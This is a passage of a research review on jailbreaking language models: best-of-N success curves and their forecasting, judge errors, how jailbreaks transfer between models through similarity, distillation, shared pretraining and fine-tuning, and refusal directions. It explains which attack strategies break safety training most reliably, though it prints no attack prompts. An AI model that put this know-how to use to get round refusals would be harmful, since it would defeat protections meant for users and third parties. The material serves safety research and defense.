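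*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that an exponential crossover can also appear because a test set is finite. In a set of three requests whose chances of being broken on each attempt (p) are 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the expected unbroken share is 75% after 10 attempts, 42% after 100 and 12% after 1,000, which looks like a gradual decline. After 10,000 attempts, it is below 0.002%. By then the hardest request accounts for nearly all of the expected unbroken share, so the average falls exponentially, as it does for any single request. A larger set would probably include harder requests and delay this drop.

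Biroli tested this by drawing random subsets of different sizes from 400 requests sent to Qwen2.5-3B. The larger the subset, the later its curve turned exponential. If the model had a true minimum chance of breaking, the turn would eventually settle at a fixed number of attempts, however many requests the set contained. The result therefore supports the finite-dataset explanation for that experiment. It doesn't show that Halder and colleagues' crossover had the same cause, because an attack that gives every request at least a 10% chance of success would produce exponential growth in a test set of any size.

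The judge's errors can also create an artificial minimum. Biroli's main judge was Granite Guardian, an automatic classifier. A blind manual check of replies from Qwen2.5-3B found that only 14% of those flagged by Granite were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the stricter HarmBench classifier. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all of Granite's flags were wrong, and these false flags made up about 1.4% of replies. At that rate, even an unbreakable request has about a 76% chance of counting as broken within 100 attempts.

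False positives therefore matter most in the part of the curve that distinguishes a power law from an exponential. With Granite's labels, Qwen2.5-3B's curve reached its hardest request after about 100 attempts. With HarmBench's labels, the fitted model put this point at about 20,000 attempts, beyond the end of the experiment. Halder and colleagues also used an automatic judge for their curves, so part of the minimum they measured may come from the judge's errors.

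### A barrier for the request and another for the variation

Biroli's more basic objection is that the curve was never a true power law. In Biroli's model, each request has a baseline barrier A, which stays the same however an augmentation changes the prompt. Each augmentation adds a random barrier B. The chance that a single reply is harmful is

p = e^(−A − B/T),

with a maximum of 1, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, a request with A = 2 would break on about 5% of replies to an augmentation with B = 1, but on only 0.25% of replies to one with B = 4.

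A follows a normal distribution across requests. For any one request, B follows an exponential distribution, so low barriers are more common than high ones. The average height of B differs between requests. Five numbers describe how a model responds to a given kind of augmentation: the center and spread of A, the center and spread of a parameter that sets the average height of B, and the correlation between A and that parameter.

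The model also separates two budgets that a single count of attempts combines. If an attacker tries N augmentations and samples M replies to each, the chance that a request survives is

[average over augmentations of (1 − p)^M]^N.

Suppose 5% of augmentations always jailbreak a model on a given request and the others never do. Trying 100 random augmentations once each would succeed 99.4% of the time, while sampling 100 replies to one random augmentation would succeed 5% of the time. If every augmentation instead gave each reply a 5% chance, both methods would succeed 99.4% of the time. For the same total number of replies, using a new augmentation each time is on average at least as effective as reusing one. This is consistent with Hughes and colleagues' finding that varied requests broke models far more often than unchanged ones.

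Averaging over augmentations gives each request a single combined barrier, which is approximately normally distributed across requests. The values of p then follow a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms are normally distributed. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with p extremely close to zero than any Beta distribution, so fewer very hard requests remain after many attempts. The exponent therefore keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

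The exponent rose in this way in the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B. With Granite's labels, it grew from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. At a constant exponent of 0.33, ten times as many attempts would leave 47% of the surviving requests unbroken, compared with 13% at 0.89. With HarmBench's labels, the exponent rose from 0.13 to 0.65. No single request dominated the average in this range, so the small number of requests can't explain the rise.

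Biroli fitted the statistical model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The table converts some of the fitted logarithms into barrier heights and probabilities.

| Model | Baseline barrier | Typical average augmentation barrier | Typical chance per attempt | Spread of combined barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base model | 0.56 | 0.13 | 49% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.14 | 8.1 | 1% | 1.76 |
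| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 2.5 | 5% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 7.2 | 6% | 1.89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.68 | 0.4 | 5% | 0.69 |

The base model is Qwen2.5-7B before developers trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both barriers are low in the base model and much higher in the trained version, so the resistance comes from that later training.

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 break at similar typical rates for different reasons. Most of Gemma's resistance comes from the baseline barrier, which no augmentation changes, so attacks on it succeed mainly through a lucky reply. Llama has a low baseline barrier and a high average augmentation barrier, and it breaks mostly when a particular augmentation's barrier happens to be low. Gemma and Qwen2.5-3B also have similar spreads, so their success curves should look much alike, although the balance between their barriers differs. Models whose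 curves have the same form, or are even nearly identical, can therefore break in different ways.

The table doesn't rank the models by safety, because Biroli chose the strength of the random changes separately for the trained models, aiming for a typical success rate of 1% to 5%. Most of the experiments also required white-box access, because they added random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, instead of changing the text. A smaller test that changed letters in the text, on Qwen2.5-3B alone, supported the same form of statistical model but gave different parameters.

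The formula describes the effect of temperature less well. With data from a temperature of 1, it predicted success rates on Qwen2.5-3B fairly well at four temperatures between 0.5 and 1.5. But as the temperature approaches 0, B/T grows without limit and the predicted success rate falls to zero. Hughes and colleagues still broke models at temperature 0, and the success rate on Claude 3 Opus hardly changed. The formula must therefore fail at very low temperatures, at least for the text changes they used.

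### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer may want to estimate what fraction of requests would jailbreak a model within 1,000 attempts without running all of them. The simplest forecast uses each request's observed success rate as its true p. This is too low for requests that haven't succeeded yet, because it sets their p to zero. A request with a true p of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing in all of its first 100 attempts, but a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

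Feng and colleagues avoid this by fitting one Beta distribution to the results for all requests at once. The requests that sometimes break then help to estimate how many of the others are merely hard. If n is the number of attempts already made per request, the forecast for a larger number N is

U(N) ≈ U(n) × (n / N)^α.

With 100 attempts per request, forecasts of the success rate after 1,000 attempts had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but 1.66 matches its detailed results. The largest error was for random text changes on GPT-4.1 mini, where the forecast was 82.5% and the actual rate was 88.6% under the same judge.

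Most of the remaining errors were underestimates, which a rising exponent would produce. On Qwen2.5-7B, the exponent at 100 attempts was 0.49. If it stayed constant, about 19% of the requests that had not succeeded within 100 attempts would still not have succeeded after 3,000. The rise that Biroli measured implies about 10%. A defender who assumes a fixed power law may therefore expect a model to resist repeated attempts better than it will.

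Biroli forecast much further ahead, from at most 100 augmentations to 10,000, but only for the two instruction-trained Qwen models. With Granite's labels, the unbroken share predicted by Biroli's model was off by an average factor of about 1.2 on each Qwen model. Predictions from a Beta distribution were off by a factor of 1.6 on Qwen2.5-3B and 1.9 on Qwen2.5-7B. The difference on the smaller model matters little in practice, because it appeared only after the expected unbroken share had fallen below 0.1%, or less than one of the 400 requests. The result for the larger model is more informative. Biroli's model also gave the better forecasts with the stricter labels.

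Biroli based the forecast for each request on 30,000 replies (300 to each of the 100 augmentations), three times as many as in the run being forecast. The results support the log-normal account of the curve, but they don't show that 100 ordinary attempts are enough to predict 10,000. The evidence also comes from a single preprint and hasn't been extended to leading commercial models.

A defender can reasonably forecast the share of requests that will break under a budget about ten times the size of the sample, and can extend the forecast to new requests of the same kind. When Biroli fitted the model to half of the requests and predicted the other half, the average error with the stricter labels was a factor of 1.2 or less. With Granite's labels on Qwen2.5-3B, the average error was nearly a factor of 3, because one or two requests determined the end of the curve.

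It is much harder to predict whether an individual hard request will eventually be broken. If 100 attempts at a request all fail, its p could be as high as 3% or exactly zero. Feng and colleagues show that the formula can allow for unbreakable requests, which make the success rate level off below 100%, but a small sample isn't enough to tell how many there are. When Biroli counted only replies that both judges flagged, 39 of the 400 requests on Qwen2.5-3B and 43 on Qwen2.5-7B were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, and even these may break eventually.

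A success rate from one attempt per request is also a poor guide to which attack will be more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1 mini, ADV-LLM did better than random text changes on the first attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, the success rate as measured by the HarmBench classifier was 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for random text changes. Forecasts for a different attack or model require a new sample.

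How a defender divides that sample between requests and attempts per request also affects the forecast. In a simulation with 10,000 total attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely from about 1,000 requests with 10 attempts each. More attempts at fewer requests gave a less reliable estimate, because the forecast depends on how difficulty varies across requests.

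## Controlled comparisons of which models break on the same prompts

To find out whether models share weaknesses, researchers can send the same jailbreak prompts to many models and compare the results prompt by prompt. This shows which prompts break each model, which a success curve can't show. Two large studies have done this, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict. One attributes jailbreak transfer to similarities in how models represent text internally. The other found that even models trained on the same data in the same way break on noticeably different prompts.

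### Similar models and the jailbreaks they share

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. It applied 33 published jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten replies to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much useful harmful content it contained. A revised version appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026).

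A prompt's strength on one model is its average score over the ten replies. The prompt counts as a success on another model if any of that model's ten replies scores at least 0.5. A single reply would have been a poor measure, because for nearly one in five prompts the ten scores ranged all the way from 0 to 1.

To measure how similar two models are, Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless instructions, so that refusal would play no direct part. A model turns each instruction into lists of numbers called activations as it processes the text. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through the model's layers. These numbers are not directly comparable between models, which can have lists of different lengths and arrange the same information differently. But it is possible to compare which instructions each model places close together. For every instruction,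 the researchers found the 100 others with the closest activations in the same model, and then calculated

similarity = neighbor pairs found in both models / neighbor pairs found in at least one of them.

If two models share 50 of their 100 neighbors for every instruction, their similarity is 0.33, because 50 of the 150 distinct neighbors are shared. Two models with unrelated neighbors would share about one in 100 by chance, for a similarity of about 0.005. Few pairs in the study scored above 0.5.

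The transfer measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which shows how well a prompt's strength on one model predicts its success on another. It is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that broke the second model was stronger on the first model than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the second. A value of 0.5 means that strength on the first model does not help predict success on the second, and 1 means that it separates successes from failures perfectly. Angell and colleagues averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer for each pair of models, which hides the asymmetries that Ball and colleagues found with suffixes.

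Highly similar models never had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar models also had a high one, so similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary for transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that it strengthens with scale. But only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The 2025 text describes the relationship using scatter plots and gives no correlation coefficient.

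Similarity may also reflect other things that two models have in common. Models from one family usually share training data and safety methods, and some pairs in the study, such as Gemma 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, are successive versions of one model. The researchers chose the layer at 80% depth because it best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models. A strategy that works on nearly every model also raises the AUROC for every pair, even if the two models share no particular weakness.

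In the 2026 version, Angell and colleagues also report that prompts asking a model to play a persona transferred far more often than prompts that hid the request in a cipher. They suggest that natural-language prompts exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of particular models. Differences in ability could also explain the gap. A cipher prompt can produce a useful harmful reply only if the model can decode it, and a model with 500 million parameters may fail to decode a prompt that one with 70 billion can. The smaller model then looks resistant for a reason unrelated to its safety training.

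### Training one model to imitate another

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training a student model on a teacher model's replies (distillation), then measured transfer again. Zou and colleagues had proposed a similar experiment to find out whether Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's replies explained their attacks' high success rates on GPT-3.5.

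Angell and colleagues distilled Llama 3.1 8B into Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-7B into Llama 3.2 3B, and Gemma 2 27B into Qwen2.5-14B. They trained each student for one pass over its teacher's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the data are harmless, so they added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. The teacher was given no harmful requests, so the training data contained no examples of how it refuses them.

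The similarity between Gemma 2 27B and its student rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbors to about 59 out of the 100 for each instruction. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the increase came early in training. Distillation between two models of the same family hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because developers often make the smaller models in a family by distilling larger ones, or train both on the same data.

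Distillation also raised the average success on the teacher of prompts that were strong on the student. This held in all three pairs and at every threshold the researchers used to define a strong prompt. They also optimized new GCG suffixes on each student before and after distillation, and the suffixes from the distilled students transferred better in every comparison.

These results are the best evidence that imitation can pass on vulnerabilities without any harmful data from the teacher. They support the idea that Vicuna was a good surrogate for GPT-3.5 partly because it had learned from ChatGPT. But the experiment covers only three pairs, with one training run for each.

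Measuring transfer only among strong prompts can also mislead, because distillation can change which prompts are strong on the student. Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong on a student before distillation and 300 of them break the teacher, a transfer rate of 30%. If the student learns from the added refusals to resist the 400 weakest prompts, only 50 of which break the teacher, then 250 of the remaining 600 break the teacher. The rate rises to 42% although the two models share no new weakness. Testing the same prompts on a third, unrelated model would reveal this effect, because transfer to that model would rise too. In the 2025 version, Angell and colleagues describe transfer only to the teacher.

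### Repeated pretraining on the same data

Models from different companies differ in their data, size, design and safety training, so comparing them can't show which of these factors causes two models to break on the same prompts. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) varied one factor at a time. They asked whether repeating the base model's full pretraining on the same data would produce a model with the same weaknesses.

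The comparison started with DataDecide, a public collection of base models that covers 25 data recipes. Each recipe is a choice of data sources and of rules for filtering and mixing them. For each recipe, DataDecide has three one-billion-parameter models that differ only in the pretraining seed, a number that fixes the random choice of starting parameters and the order of the training data.

Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 base models the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They trained each base model twice, using different post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Every model answered the same 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The prompts came from public benchmarks, and the researchers removed any that overlapped with the safety training data.

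WildGuard, a classifier, labeled each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. A model's vulnerability profile lists its non-refusal rate on each prompt, excluding incoherent replies. Two models with highly correlated profiles tend to break on the same prompts, even if one breaks more often overall.

With only 20 replies per prompt, chance makes even two identical models look different. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues first estimated how reliable each profile was. They calculated one profile from a model's odd-numbered replies and another from its even-numbered replies. If h is the correlation between these two halves, the reliability of the full profile is

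ρ = 2h / (1 + h).

They then divided the measured correlation r between models a and b by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

corrected r = r / √(ρa × ρb).

For example, if the halves correlate at 0.90 in both models, each model's reliability is about 0.95. A measured correlation of 0.93 then becomes 0.98, and one of 0.77 becomes 0.81. The correction removes noise from limited sampling, but not any consistent errors by the judge.

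The average corrected correlation was 0.984 between two models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models from runs on different data. A new pretraining run therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, while changing the data lowered it by only another 0.032. This order held in all 25 data recipes, where the drop from a new run ranged from 0.145 to 0.209.

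The effect also appeared in smaller models. The table shows the corrected correlations for the data recipe that Chang and colleagues studied most closely.

| Parameters | Same pretraining run | Different run, same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.988 | 0.784 | 0.204 |
| 300 million | 0.981 | 0.770 | 0.211 |
| 1 billion | 0.985 | 0.814 | 0.171 |

The difference is somewhat smaller at one billion parameters, but three sizes are too few to establish a trend, and all of these models are very small by current standards. Chang and colleagues chose small models because the experiment needs several complete pretraining runs on the same data. They cite an estimate of about 15,000 GPU-hours to train one seven-billion-parameter model. It is therefore unknown whether larger models would differ as much from run to run.

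The choice of safety data did not seem to matter. Replacing the safety examples with others from five public sources gave a difference of 0.178, compared with 0.175 for the same base models and seeds under the original data. The researchers tried this on only one data recipe, and every model in the study went through the same two kinds of safety training.

### The seed and the run

The drop may occur because different seeds give models different starting parameters or a different order of training data. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating the pretraining of one base model twice with its original seed, so that the repeated runs started from the same parameters and used the same data in the same order.

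Models from separate runs with the same seed had a corrected correlation of 0.844, slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models from a single run. The two repeated runs, which used the same hardware and software, had a correlation of 0.851 with each other.

In two further runs, the researchers combined the starting parameters of one base model with the data order of another. Models that shared only the starting parameters had a correlation of 0.822, as did models that shared only the data order. Models that shared neither had a correlation of 0.823.

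The remaining source of randomness is the computing hardware. GPUs run many calculations in parallel and don't always combine the results in the same order, which causes tiny rounding differences. Over a long training run, these differences apparently grow until the finished models refuse different prompts. So two models can have noticeably different weaknesses even if every training choice was the same. All of these repeated runs reproduced base models from a single data recipe, so it is less certain how closely same-seed runs would agree under other recipes.

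### Separating the prompt from the model

As in the best-of-N study, the models agree partly because some requests are easier to jailbreak on any model. Here they also agree partly because some jailbreak templates are more effective in general.

Chang and colleagues could separate these effects on 1,212 of their prompts, each combining one of 91 human-written templates with one of 300 harmful requests. For each model, they estimated how much every template and every request raised or lowered the non-refusal rate, and subtracted both effects. For example, if a model's average non-refusal rate is 60%, a template adds 15 percentage points and a request adds 10, the expected rate for that combination is 85%. If the actual rate is 90%, the remaining 5 points are specific to that pairing of template and request.

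The average correlation of these remainders was 0.525 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs on the same data. Before the subtraction, the difference on the same prompts was 0.210. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the average correlation of the remainders across different runs is at most about 0.475. Much of the agreement between separate runs therefore comes from templates and requests that are generally effective. Models from the same run also agree on which particular combinations of template and request work, much more than models from separate runs do.

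Chang and colleagues estimated each template's strength separately for every model, so the subtraction removes both the difficulty that all models share and any unusual vulnerability of one run to a template. Such differences between runs were large.

### What carries over to another run

Chang and colleagues also measured how well jailbreaks found on one model worked on another. The table compares the three kinds of model pairs.

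| Measure | Same run | Different run, same data | Different run and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable jailbreaks that are also reliable on the second model | 75.0% | 60.9% | 58.7% |
| Non-refusal rate of the second model on the first model's most effective tenth of prompts, relative to the first model | 99.4% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Best of 91 templates stays best | 67% | 27% | – |
| Second model reverses the order of two templates that were 10 to 20 points apart | 2.2% | 25.3% | 26.6% |

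A reliable jailbreak here is a prompt that a model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten. This strict threshold explains much of the apparent difference between the first two rows in how much is lost when the run changes. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of 95% has a 92% chance of working at least 18 times out of 20, but if its rate on another model is 85%, the chance is only 40%. A modest drop in the rate can therefore remove many prompts from the reliable group. The threshold also explains why even models from the same run agree on only three-quarters of these prompts.

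The second row is probably more relevant to an attacker. The prompts that worked best on one model worked almost as often on models from other runs, even when the data also differed. Chang and colleagues chose these prompts using half of the first model's replies and measured its success rate on the other half, so chance successes during selection did not inflate that rate.

The best template is much less stable. The same template was best for both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run but in only 27% of pairs from different runs, which is still far above the roughly 1% expected by chance with 91 templates. Some of the disagreement comes from noise, because each template appeared in only 5 to 24 prompts and even models from the same run often disagreed. But noise can't account for the gap between same-run and different-run pairs, and the changes aren't limited to near-ties.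 When one template led another by more than 20 percentage points, a model from a different run reversed the order 8.9% of the time, compared with 0.05% for a model from the same run. A ranking of attacks measured on one model is therefore partly specific to that model's pretraining run. Chang and colleagues chose how to group these leads after seeing the data, although they had fixed the predictions for their main comparisons in advance.

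A vulnerability profile can also identify which pretraining run a model came from. For each of the 75 runs, the researchers took one of its two models and looked for the most similar profile among the other models, one from each run. They found the correct run every time, and 98% of the time on average when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. The profiles were much less reliable for identifying the data recipe. When the researchers compared models from a held-out run with the average profile for each recipe, they found the right recipe in 24 of 50 cases (48%), against 4% expected by chance.

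The data matter more for how often a model breaks. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in average vulnerability to the data recipe, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the post-training seed, although the uncertainty is large (the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%). When they compared two recipes using only one model from each, the result still contradicted the order based on all six models per recipe 23.4% of the time.

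### The judge and the choice of prompts

WildGuard missed many refusals on jailbreak prompts. Its labels gave an average non-refusal rate of 52.8%, which Chang and colleagues adjusted to 27.8% after checking the labels. A reply that is not a refusal may also be wrong or useless, especially from a model with one billion parameters. The study therefore measures whether models refused, while Angell and colleagues' judge also required the reply to contain useful harmful content.

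Errors by the judge could explain some of the difference between same-run and different-run pairs. Two models from one run often give nearly identical replies, and if the judge mislabels both in the same way, the models will look more alike than they are. To check this, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 replies from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each reply or how WildGuard had labeled it. With their labels, the uncorrected correlation was 0.156 higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs. With WildGuard's labels on the same replies, it was 0.203 higher. Judge errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but its exact size is uncertain because the interval around the hand-labeled estimate runs from 0.036 to 0.294.

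Consistent judging errors are a greater problem when measuring how much unrelated models agree. If WildGuard misses refusals on certain kinds of prompts regardless of the model, every model will look vulnerable to those prompts in its profile. Some of the 0.779 correlation could therefore reflect weaknesses in WildGuard rather than in the models it judged.

The choice of prompts probably also raised the agreement. People tend to collect and share jailbreaks that have worked on several models, so public benchmarks may overrepresent prompts that exploit common weaknesses. The study did not optimize any prompts against its models. If GCG suffixes overfit to their surrogates, they might carry over from one run to another much less often, but the benchmark prompts can't test this.

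### Fine-tuned descendants

Many companies fine-tune a model that another developer has released instead of pretraining their own. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, tested whether the fine-tuned model inherits the original's jailbreaks. They optimized GCG prompts on several released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. Fine-tuned models were consistently more vulnerable to prompts optimized on their own source model than to prompts optimized on an unrelated one.

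The "pretrained" models in Tan and colleagues' study had already gone through safety training before their release. The fine-tuned versions inherited both that safety training and the pretraining run, so the comparison can't show which of the two carried the vulnerability. Chang and colleagues gave the same base model two separate courses of safety training, and the results agreed almost perfectly. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the vulnerability a fine-tuned model inherits comes from the pretraining run. This is an inference, because Tan and colleagues did not compare separate runs, and Chang and colleagues used benchmark prompts instead of GCG.

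The transfer rate in *One Leak Away* is the share of all tested prompts that break both the source and the target, so it also depends on how easily GCG breaks the source. This affects the sizes of the differences, but it can't explain a consistent advantage for each model's own source, because that would require every source to be easier to break than all the others.

Tan and colleagues could also use the source model's activations alone to partly predict which prompts would transfer to the fine-tuned model. They used this information to develop a more transferable attack and a defense. A company that fine-tunes a public model should therefore expect jailbreaks for the original to work on its version, even if it keeps that version private.

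Inheritance may also help explain why Hofer and colleagues' prompt-injection strings transferred within the Qwen family but rarely to other companies' models. Chang and colleagues' results suggest that sharing training data would not be enough by itself, since a shared data recipe raised the correlation by only 0.032. Distillation within the family or shared safety training could explain the transfer, but neither study tested these explanations on those Qwen models.

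### From large models to small ones

Most transfer attacks go from a small open model to a large commercial one. Cai and colleagues studied transfer in the opposite direction, to see whether a small model could detect jailbreaks aimed at a large one. They used the automated attacks GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN to make 30,000 prompts for three models from the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Phi-3 families. They then sent the prompts to six much smaller models with 125 million to one billion parameters.

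Transfer rates varied widely between models and attacks. Sampling up to 35 replies from the small model hardly changed them, as expected, because the rate averages over replies instead of counting a prompt as successful if any reply is unsafe. The researchers found the contrast with harmless prompts useful. Small models almost never gave unsafe replies to ordinary questions, but GCG prompts for the large models often produced unsafe replies in at least some samples.

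The defense has a small model write 20 draft replies to each prompt. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, then checks the drafts. If the classifier flags more than 15% of them, the system blocks the prompt. Otherwise the prompt goes to the large model. Compared with using the same classifier on the prompt alone, this reduced the share of missed attacks by 57% for GCG prompts and 7.74% for AutoDAN prompts, an average of 32.4%. The system answered 98% of harmless prompts, the same share as with the classifier alone.

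The main advantage of checking the drafts instead of the large model's finished reply is speed. In one test with AutoDAN prompts on Llama 3 70B, the average time to detect an attack fell from 101.6 seconds to less than one second. Checking the drafts also reduced missed attacks by 17.38% on average, but the reduction varied too much between settings (standard deviation 44.65%) to be dependable.

These results are limited evidence of shared weaknesses, because the prompts differ in subject as well as in whether they contain a jailbreak. A very small model may write something unsafe because the prompt mentions a harmful subject and the model is poor at refusing. Transfer was strongest to OPT-125M and SmolLM-135M, two of the smallest models in the test, which fits that explanation. Sending the same harmful requests without a jailbreak would show how much the jailbreak contributed. The defense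 can work either way, because it only requires harmful and harmless prompts to produce different drafts.

### How much of a profile is common

We can use the correlations from Chang and colleagues to roughly estimate how much of its vulnerability profile a model shares with others. Suppose each profile is the sum of four independent parts, one common to all the models and the other three depending on the data, the pretraining run and the post-training seed respectively. If all the profiles have the same total variance, the correlation between two of them equals the share of that variance that comes from the parts they have in common.

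| Part of the profile | Calculation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Common to all 150 models | 0.779 | 77.9% |
| Data recipe | 0.811 − 0.779 | 3.2% |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 − 0.811 | 17.3% |
| Post-training seed | 1 − 0.984 | 1.6% |

This division is an inference from the published averages, and Chang and colleagues do not report it. If it is right, most of the variation between prompts is common even to models with no shared ancestry, while about a sixth is specific to one pretraining run and would disappear if the developer trained the model again.

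The common part includes shared weaknesses, differences in how difficult the requests are, and any consistent errors by WildGuard. All 150 models have the same design and size and learned to refuse from the same examples, which may make them agree more than models from different companies would. The 77.9% share is therefore a poor estimate for, say, a Claude model and a GPT model.

The two large studies are compatible if separate pretraining runs lead to somewhat different representations. Angell and colleagues found that models with similar representations break on similar prompts. Two models made from one base model should have very similar representations, while models from separate runs on the same data may differ more. That would explain why sharing a run matters a lot while sharing data matters little. It would also fit the distillation results, because a student that imitates a teacher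 learns from the outcome of that teacher's run, including any effects of chance.

Neither study establishes this link. Angell and colleagues did not compare repeated runs on the same data, and Chang and colleagues mainly compared behavior, not representations. Chang and colleagues released their models' weights, so other researchers could calculate the neighbor-based similarity for each kind of pair and check whether it falls along with the correlation between profiles. They could also optimize suffixes on one model, then test them on a second model from the same run and a third from another run on the same data. If the suffixes lost much more of their effect on the third model than the benchmark prompts did, that would show that optimized attacks rely more on weaknesses specific to one run.

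## Evidence from inside the models

Angell and colleagues' similarity measure compares how two models arrange harmless instructions, but it doesn't show what changes inside a model when a jailbreak works. Researchers with white-box access can study this directly by recording a model's activations with and without the jailbreak. If the same jailbreak causes the same kind of change in two models, that would support the shared-weakness hypothesis and help explain it.

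### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They found such a direction in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, using a simple subtraction:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests.

For example, suppose each activation had only two numbers (real models have thousands), and the average activation was (4, 1) on harmful requests and (0, 1) on harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction runs along the first number. A request with an activation of (3, 2) has a refusal component of 3, and removing that component leaves (0, 2). Removing this component from real models' activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding to it made them refuse harmless ones. This is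 stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the activations and saw the behavior change.

Later work suggests that more than one direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that refusal depends on a cone, the set of all directions made by mixing several basic ones in positive amounts. Any direction in the cone can control refusal. In the Qwen2.5 family, the directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions, and effectiveness fell faster in the smaller models.

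*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of questions too vague to answer and of tasks beyond a model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds of refusal typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way. The choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing information.

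When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests fell sharply, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the vague or impossible requests. The study tested only three models, with seven to nine billion parameters.

The subtraction may also mix two things, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in causing refusals. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, measured in the request itself, from a refusal direction, measured just after the request. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful.

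How a jailbreak works could therefore depend on both the jailbreak and the model. A drop in the refusal component in two models would be consistent with a shared weakness but wouldn't prove one.

### One text in two sets of coordinates

Separately trained models don't store information in the same places, so a refusal direction from one model is usually meaningless in another. The same text can still affect both, because each model converts it into its own activations. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues proved this for a simple case in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025).

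Suppose a second invented model computes exactly the same function as the first but stores its two numbers in the opposite order, so its refusal direction runs along the second number. If a suffix changes the first model's activation from (3, 2) to (−1, 2), it changes the second model's from (2, 3) to (2, −1). The refusal component falls from 3 to −1 in both. But adding the first model's change, (−4, 0), directly to the second model's activation gives (−2, 3). The refusal component is still 3, so the attack fails.

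In the general version, the first model's activation for an input x is φ(x), and its output is w · φ(x), where w is a fixed list of weights. The second model has the activation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that changes the coordinates. Q and its inverse cancel, so the two models produce the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects them equally. A change δ to the activation itself alters the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by

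w · (Qδ),

which is usually different.

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, the best attack on the first model's activations is as likely to push the second model's output away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The size of its effect on the second model is typically about √(2/(πH)) times that on the first, where H is the number of values in an activation. For H = 4,096, a common size in models with seven billion parameters, that is about 1.2%. The chance that the attack keeps at least a tenth of its effect is less than three in a billion.

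The proof shows that different coordinates don't prevent a text from transferring between models that compute the same function. Because it assumes that the function is the same, it doesn't show that real models share weaknesses. Chang and colleagues found that even models trained on the same data in the same way refuse different prompts, so real models agree only partly.

The proof also helps explain why Angell and colleagues could compare models by their neighbors. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the distances between them unchanged, so two models can have the same neighbors even if their coordinates differ.

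### How far a suffix moves the activations

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to study why some GCG suffixes work on many requests. They measured how large a request's refusal component is without the suffix, how much the suffix reduces it (the "push"), and how far the suffix moves the activation in all other directions. In the invented example, the refusal component is 3, the push is 4, and the movement in other directions is 0.

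They then fitted a logistic regression to 990,000 request-suffix pairs for each of four models, leaving out pairs in which the suffix was made for that request. The table's first four columns of figures cover suffixes tested on the model they were made on, and the last covers suffixes made on Llama 3.2 and tested on Qwen. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a jailbreak when a measure rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

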